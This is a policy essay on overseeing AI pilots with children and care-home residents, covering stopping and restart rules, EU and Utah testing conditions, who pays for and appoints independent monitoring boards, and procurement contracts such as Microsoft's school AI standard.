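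The state's page on the pilot, *ElizaChat*, describes a phased rollout in participating districts, with parental consent, risk assessments and immediate escalation to trusted adults. It gives no results and no number of pupils, missed-alert rate or event that would hold back the next phase. Utah's published conditions for expansion are therefore stricter for acne cream than for a chatbot that teenagers may tell about suicidal thoughts.

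Doctors can check a prescription before it goes to the pharmacy, but having an adult approve every reply to a pupil would ruin the conversation. An early stage could instead limit the app to perhaps 20 pupils during school hours, with a counsellor able to join any chat. Before expanding, the company would have to show that the app raised an alert for every clear crisis in a set of invented messages, and that an adult responded to each alert within minutes. Utah's programme can also give companies a period, such as 30 days, to correct a breach without penalty, which is reasonable for a late report but far too long for a broken alert.

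### European rules for tests in the real world

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions in Article 60 for testing certain high-risk systems on real people before sale. It covers listed uses, including AI that evaluates learning outcomes and steers a pupil's learning, so many adaptive tutors would qualify. A care-home companion may not be on the list at all, even though its users are more vulnerable. The main conditions are:

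- The national market surveillance authority must approve a testing plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval.
- The test may last six months, with an extension of up to six more if the company notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data.
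- People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection.
- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's output.

Silent approval is a poor safeguard for tests on children, because an understaffed authority could approve a test without reading the plan. The time limit is more useful because it forces a decision. But six months is shorter than a school year, and even twelve months would have been too short to show the full exam losses in the Chinese data.

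Under the Act, a company must report a serious incident and take immediate steps to reduce the risk. It must suspend the test only if it cannot reduce the risk, although the authority can also order a suspension. Utah's rule for its acne and physical therapy pilots is stricter, because a severe adverse event immediately ends autonomous operation and returns every case to human review. The Act does not define "appropriate" protection or require an independent monitoring board. A sponsor could fill both gaps by putting a board and harm thresholds in its testing plan.

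The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these testing rules but postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a company may therefore find it easier to sell an AI tutor to schools than to test it formally.

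### How to switch a tool off safely

Staff can switch off an AI tool in seconds, but its users will still need the help it provided. Doctronic and the state can each end their agreement at any time, and the company's legal protection stops when the notice arrives. A patient with three tablets left would then need a doctor quickly. The sponsor should arrange a substitute for the tool before launch and test it by turning the tool off for a planned day.

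The substitute may take more staff time than the sponsor expects. If 20 residents each talk to a companion device for half an hour a day, replacing those conversations takes ten hours of staff time a day, more than a full shift. A home that has cut its evening staff since the device arrived can't provide that, so homes should keep staffing levels unchanged until the pilot is over. Schools should likewise keep their old software licences.

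People who rely on the tool should hear about the change from someone they know. If the danger is not immediate, a resident who talks to the device every evening could have a week or two of shorter conversations, with a carer joining in. If it is immediate, someone has to explain the change the same day, and may need to repeat the explanation to a resident with dementia.

The sponsor also has to preserve evidence, including the logs and the settings in use when the tool was switched off, which it should save before the supplier changes them. It should keep following up former users, because losing track of them would make the tool look safer than it was. Some participants may ask for their data to be deleted, as European law allows, so the sponsor should tell participants before the pilot which records it must keep to investigate an injury. It should store those records separately from research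 data.

### Pupils who depend on the tool

Stopping a pilot can itself do harm. A pupil with cerebral palsy, whose speech strangers find hard to follow, might use an AI tool that turns her speech into text. This lets her answer in class without waiting for an assistant. If the board switches the tool off because other pupils are using it to write their essays, she has to wait for an assistant again, which is a greater loss than the convenience her classmates give up.

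This is a strong objection to stopping everyone at once. New York's exemption for assistive technology addresses the problem, but an exemption alone could leave the pupils who most need protection with a faulty product. If the tool sometimes reverses her meaning, she may have more trouble correcting it than anyone else. The board should compare the tool with what she would actually have without it, and ask her which she prefers. If she would have an assistant for only two lessons a day, a transcript with occasional errors may be much better than nothing in the others, but that would not justify keeping a tool that sent her private remarks to the whole class.

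The board can often restrict the pilot instead of stopping it completely, such as by keeping the tool on for named pupils with an adult checking its output. Closing the pilot to new users is least disruptive, because pupils who have never used the tool have not arranged their work around it and its benefit may still be unproven. From the first day, each pupil who depends on the tool should have a written plan covering who decides about her access and what she will use if the tool fails.

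### What must change before a restart

The conditions for resuming depend on why the pilot stopped, and the charter should set them out before anyone is under pressure to restart.

| Reason for stopping | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|
| A clear fault, such as a missed disclosure of abuse | The supplier has found the cause, and the corrected version passes new tests as well as the one it failed |
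| More harm than in the comparison group, with no known cause | The sponsor has changed something that could plausibly explain the harm, and a new comparison is ready |
| Missing or unreliable data | Test events reach the independent statistician correctly |
| Families object to the pilot | They have a workable way to refuse, and know who will check the tool |
| No worthwhile benefit | None; a substantially different product needs a new pilot |

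A quiet month after a pause is weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a home averages two falls a month among residents using a device, and pauses the pilot whenever there are five or more in a month. Chance alone will produce that many in about one month out of 19. After the pause, the number will probably drop back towards two even if the supplier changed nothing, and the supplier can present this as a 60% improvement. The board should ask for evidence about the cause, such as a test that the old version fails and the new one passes.

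A corrected tool should normally restart at an earlier stage than the one it had reached. If it failed with 5,000 pupils, 50 pupils should try the new version first, under supervision, while the old count of harms continues alongside a new one. A pilot that stopped only because of a broken data link need not go back a stage once the link is repaired, because the tool itself has not changed. The board should approve the restart in writing. The sponsor should tell users what went wrong and ask again for their consent, since some agreed to the pilot before they knew about the risk.

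## Who should pay for the oversight, and who should run it?

A monitoring board that can suspend a pilot or approve a restart needs money, members, data and someone to carry out its decisions. A separate organisation could provide each of these, but often one provides them all. The supplier of a care chatbot might pay the board, choose its members, store the conversations on its own servers and control the off switch. It could then weaken the board by cutting its budget, appointing friends, sending incomplete logs or taking a month to act on its decisions.

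Paying is the safest of these four roles to leave with the supplier, as long as the supplier commits the money before the pilot starts and others hold the remaining three roles.

### Four ways to pay

| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry drug trial | The company | The company | Reviewers may want the company to hire them again |
| Trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health | A public agency | Often the same agency | The agency has a stake in the trials it chose |
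| Trial funded by England's Education Endowment Foundation | A charity, largely with public money | The charity | It can test only a few products |
| US drug review | Companies, through fees | The regulator | The regulator comes to depend on the industry |

In most industry drug trials, the company pays for the monitoring board and appoints its members. This spares taxpayers the cost, and the company has a reason to make the board credible because the regulator may ask about it. Regulators usually don't ask about oversight when a company sells an AI tutor to a school district.

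Research in medicine and education suggests that it matters who pays for an evaluation. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. In education, *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found substantially larger effects when a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned the evaluation. Such differences may arise partly because companies choose to test their most promising products, though Wolf and colleagues argue that this does not explain the gap they found. Neither study looked at monitoring boards, so they don't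 show how often a payer influences a decision to stop.

A public research funder can both pay for a trial and appoint its monitoring board. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which had no drug to sell, did both for the arrhythmia trial, and the board recommended dropping two of the drugs. This arrangement is less safe for AI pilots when the funder is a ministry that has already promised the tool to voters.

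The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) is an independent charity, set up with government money, that pays for trials of teaching programmes. It publishes disappointing results as well as good ones. Accelerated Reader, a web-based reading programme, produced three months' extra progress in one trial and none in a later trial with more secure findings. Pupils who used GraphoGame Rime, a phonics game, ended up a month behind the comparison group. However, these results came after the trials ended, and independent evaluation of this kind differs from monitoring pupils for harm during a trial.

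The charity also takes some industry money. Google's philanthropic arm gave it $2.4 million for a three-year project to build a guidance tool on using AI in teaching (Education Endowment Foundation, *Grant from Google.org to support the effective use of generative AI*). Nothing suggests that the grant has influenced a trial. But by the standard the FDA's draft sets for board members, the charity should let someone else appoint the board for any pilot of a Google product.

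The fourth model is a common fund. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications. A full application costs more than $4 million, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. For AI, each supplier could pay a fixed share of its contracts into a fund that appoints the boards. A 5% levy on England's AI tutoring contracts, worth up to £2.4 million, would have raised at most £120,000. The risk is that the overseers come to depend on the industry's money. Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry discuss both the fees and how quickly the agency should work. If an AI fund grew with sales, the people running it would have a similar reason not to discourage those sales.

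A contract can require a company to pay for oversight without letting it choose the overseers, and this needs no new law. In September 2026 Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The academy trains teachers and was created by a union, the American Federation of Teachers, with AI companies. Under the agreement, Microsoft must pay within a year for a study of how well AI products used in schools work for different groups of pupils. The academy or an independent university picks the researchers, who control the methods and publication. Microsoft's staff can advise the researchers but cannot choose, direct or remove them.

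Sponsors could pay for monitoring boards in the same way, but they would also have to give the boards data from the pilot. Microsoft does not have to give these researchers any pupil data, so they could be independent and still lack the evidence they need.

AFT's *10 Point Plan* (2026) calls for a research consortium "not funded by the industries being studied". The union's president, Randi Weingarten, suggested public and philanthropic money, according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* (2026). The plan also includes a tax on technology companies, but to help workers and families affected by AI, not to pay for monitoring. The union's own academy is a $23 million project with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Weingarten says the companies have kept their promise not to influence what it teaches, according to Sparks's *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big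 Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (2026).

Refusing all company money would reduce conflicts of interest, but many pilots would then have no board. It matters more that the supplier cannot choose the board's members or withdraw its funding.

### England's EdTech Testbed

England already has a public programme that could pay for such boards. In January 2026 the government announced £23 million over four years to test AI and other education technology in more than 1,000 schools and colleges (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *£23m expansion of edtech and AI pilot*). The industry had submitted more than 280 expressions of interest. Schools need better evidence. A government-funded pilot found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*).

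The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* describes the two stages of the programme, called the EdTech Testbed. In the first, a contractor chosen by the education department will run up to 100 rapid evaluations, with the charity advising on methods. In the second, the charity will spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials or other robust studies of the most promising tools, an average of about £467,000 each if all 15 go ahead. The government also plans to test its AI tutors partly through the Testbed.

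Neither stage appears to include monitoring for harm. The stated aims are to reduce workload, improve results and include all learners. The researchers who helped plan the programme warned in the Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025) that untested tools "could even introduce unintended harms", but harm is not one of the three priority areas. Neither the charity's outline of the two stages nor the official notice, Contracts Finder's *EdTech Testbed Programme procurement* (2026), mentions a monitoring board, harm threshold or stopping rule. The plans for individual studies could still add them.

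Without them, a harmful tool could pass from the first stage to the second. Suppose an AI tutor raises marks in a rapid evaluation with 200 pupils and no serious event occurs. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of pupils could still suffer one. The tutor would go on to a larger trial because it raised marks, and nobody in that trial would have been asked to look for rarer harms.

Rapid evaluations can also change the product they are testing. The planning report describes an American testbed, Leanlab Education, where such evaluations last about 8 to 12 weeks and developers update the tool between rounds. This is a good way to improve software, but a clean record may then apply mostly to versions that no longer exist.

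One standing board could oversee all 15 large trials and receive incident reports from the 100 small ones. If every evaluation used the same definitions and reporting form, the board could notice that tutors built on one company's model were overlooking disclosures in four studies.

The charity expects to spend up to £2.5 million on a second, smaller programme studying how AI affects learning, with first findings in 2027, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*. It plans up to four projects in England with pupils aged 13 to 15, who will use general tools such as ChatGPT. A central question is whether pupils learn less when they hand their thinking over to the software.

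This research is better designed to find harm than the Testbed. The invitation to bid, the Education Endowment Foundation's *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), asks for data on negative outcomes and for follow-up in case early gains turn into later losses. Researchers must also explain how they will handle safeguarding. But oversight is optional. A study "may be supported" by an independent advisory board, which would advise on design, ethics and conflicts of interest. The researchers and the charity would select the board together. The invitation does not ask for a monitoring board or a stopping rule.

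The charity gives 10% of the marks for full proposals to delivery risks, ethics, data protection and inclusion combined, and 15% to value for money. A funder that wanted monitoring could make it a condition of the grant, so that a team could not leave it out and make up the lost marks with a lower price.

### Who should run the board?

A school district or care provider knows its pupils or residents and can switch a tool off the same day. But it also chose the tool and may have praised it in public. If it alone appoints the board, the members are likely to be people it already knows, especially in a small town.

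Small providers also have too few users to see a pattern. Suppose 1% of care home residents normally have a certain serious accident each year, and a companion device raises this to 2%. A home with 30 residents would have at least one such accident in about 26% of years without the device and 45% of years with it, so the manager could learn almost nothing from a single accident. Across 100 such homes, the expected number would rise from 30 to 60 a year, and a board monitoring all of them would almost certainly notice the increase.

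A shared regional board solves both problems and makes it easier to find a statistician or a dementia specialist. Weingarten has made a similar case for pooling research, according to The Educator's Room, arguing that it makes no sense for 13,000 US school districts each to study the best ways to teach reading. But a shared board knows less about each home, may have too many pilots to watch, and fails everyone at once if it is badly chosen. Each provider should therefore keep a local person who can pause the tool and call the board.

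Unlike a regional board, a national regulator could force a supplier to hand over data. But in England the obvious candidate, the education department, has too many roles. It commissions the AI tutors, pays for tests of them and writes the product safety standards, and it now plans to certify education technology. In October, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported that details were scarce. By November, ministers had decided that the department would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if too few companies joined, according to *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026).

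If the department refused to certify a tutor it had commissioned, it would be admitting that its own programme had failed. A certificate given before sale would also have done little about Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, which changed after its trial. The scheme could be more useful if certified suppliers had to accept independent monitoring and if a body outside the department appointed the boards.

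Professional bodies have expertise but little power. At a 2026 policy summit of AMIA, a medical informatics association, Grando and Solomonides called for clinical validation and continued monitoring after release, but did not say who should pay for this work or do it (*AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, 2026). They describe an invented patient who tells a chatbot about his growing despair. When his family raises concerns, his care team cannot see what he wrote or how the software answered. A professional body could recommend a good psychiatrist for the board, but it could not make the supplier release those conversations.

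The best arrangement is therefore probably a shared board, appointed by a regional public body from people nominated by professional and user groups. Through their contracts, providers would give the board access to data and the power to suspend a pilot. A regulator would be needed mainly when a supplier or provider refused to cooperate.

### What a purchasing contract can do

A district can refuse to buy a tool unless the supplier accepts monitoring, even where no law requires it. In June 2026 J.B. Branch argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) that US states and the federal education department could use purchasing powers they already have. The memo proposes six steps:

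- set statewide rules for buying AI
- require impact assessments for high-risk systems
- ban or strictly limit predictive policing in schools
- encourage continued monitoring and plans for responding to incidents
- create state programmes that help districts and hold suppliers to account
- train superintendents and other senior managers.

The fifth step matters most for small districts. Branch points out that many of them cannot check a supplier's claims or negotiate a protective contract. A state team could write the clauses once for every district. The fourth step is too weak because it would require an assessment before purchase but merely encourage monitoring, the only way to find harm that the assessment missed. For tools that hold open-ended conversations with children, both assessment and monitoring should be conditions of sale.

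The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) recommends contracts that oblige the supplier to give notice of any change, require a new validation after updates and let the buyer refuse an update that changes the level of risk. Under such a contract, the charity that offered Tessa would have had grounds to reject the chatbot's new feature before users sought dieting advice from it.

Good contract clauses are of little use to a buyer whose business the supplier doesn't need. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Google told school districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. In early December 2026, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. Los Angeles had already switched off AI summaries in search results on school devices. If Google can give a district as large as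 Los Angeles that choice, a rural district has little chance of winning better terms alone.

Buying together gives schools more leverage. England's education department is setting up a national list of approved suppliers for the systems that hold schools' records. An official said that companies not on the list would not have "agreed to treat schools fairly" (Dyson, 2026, *DfE official hopes to improve ‘nightmare’ MIS procurement*). A similar list for AI tools could require every supplier to send logs to a shared board. In social care, a local council that pays for places in dozens of homes could put the same condition in its contracts.

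### What Microsoft has promised

Microsoft published a plain-language parents' guide to its school AI tools on 2 December 2026, but its binding promises are those it signed in September. It announced them a week after New York's moratorium (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*). Since 1 November, any US school district has been able to add these promises to its contract under the terms in Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*. Keierleber reports that about two dozen districts have shown interest and that Anthropic has since adopted the standard.

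Once the promises are in a district's contract, the district can enforce them and seek damages. Several would help a monitoring board:

- The district owns the pupils' conversations and can export them.
- It can turn products off by grade, age or type of use.
- It gets notice of important changes and can switch off new features.
- The supplier must report a data breach within 72 hours.
- Features designed to make pupils emotionally attached to the software are banned.

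The standard gives the district two of the four roles, holding the data and controlling the off switch, which is a real gain. Kelly Clancy, the New York parent leader, though, called it "a giant nothingburger" that did not deal with AI's effects on well-being and learning. She is too harsh about the privacy terms but mostly right about harm. The standard requires suppliers to test their safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, but it does not set a harm threshold or provide for a board to review what happens to pupils.

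It also covers only products designed and marketed mainly for education, which excludes a general office assistant that pupils use for homework. A district could accidentally defeat its own monitoring by choosing privacy settings that delete conversations at the end of each session, because the board would then have nothing to read after a complaint. For a pilot, the district should keep conversations securely until the board has finished its work and then delete them.

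Although the standard is described as binding, it gives companies some leeway. The academy cannot remove a supplier only because a repair is unfinished, if the supplier is working on it diligently, and a company can leave the standard with 60 days' notice. But the academy can go to court immediately over a serious threat to pupils' safety, and a district can turn the product off. Weingarten told reporters that she wanted the standard to apply across the industry but would keep pressing for state and federal laws, according to Education Week (2026). She is right to want both, because the companies least willing to sign are probably the ones that most need outside checks.

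### Do boards cost too much and slow useful tools?

A small company might reasonably object that it cannot afford a monitoring board like those used in drug trials for a £5,000 pilot. Nesta's *Edtech Innovation Testbed*, an earlier English programme, used quicker evaluations because more robust ones "can be costly and inflexible" for many products. Delay also makes people wait longer for tools that work, as the AI tools in the trial at 19 universities did.

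Board members' time is a modest part of the cost. If seven people meet four times a year for two hours and prepare for another two, they spend 112 hours in total, or about three weeks of one person's full-time work. Collecting and analysing the data and reading conversations will usually take much longer, but a responsible sponsor would have to do most of that work even without a board. A shared board can also review several pilots in one meeting.

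A board also doesn't have to slow a pilot that is going well, since it reviews results while people continue to use the tool. Most delays come between stages and before the start, when a sponsor has to find members and agree on a charter. A standing board already has members and a standard charter. It could also promise an answer within two weeks. For a low-risk tool, silence after that could count as approval, as it can under the European testing rules, but the sponsor of a tool for vulnerable people should wait for a decision.

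Who pays can depend on the risk, just as the level of oversight does.

| Pilot | Who oversees it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers plan lessons with AI, and pupils never use it | The school | The school |
| Two classes do grammar exercises with AI | One independent monitor from the shared board | The school, through a small subscription |
| Fifty classes use a tutor that can discuss anything | The shared board | Supplier and district, in advance |
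| Residents with dementia talk to a companion device | The shared board, with a dementia specialist and a member on call | Supplier and care provider, in advance |

The first row is there because some useful tools need no outside board. In one Education Endowment Foundation trial, teachers who used ChatGPT spent 31% less time preparing lessons. A teacher can read a bad worksheet and throw it away before any child sees it.

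The oversight in the last row would be expensive for a single home with 20 residents. If the supplier and the home cannot afford anyone independent to check on people who may be unable to complain, the home should not run the pilot alone. It could join a pilot that several other homes are already running under a shared board, or wait for their results.
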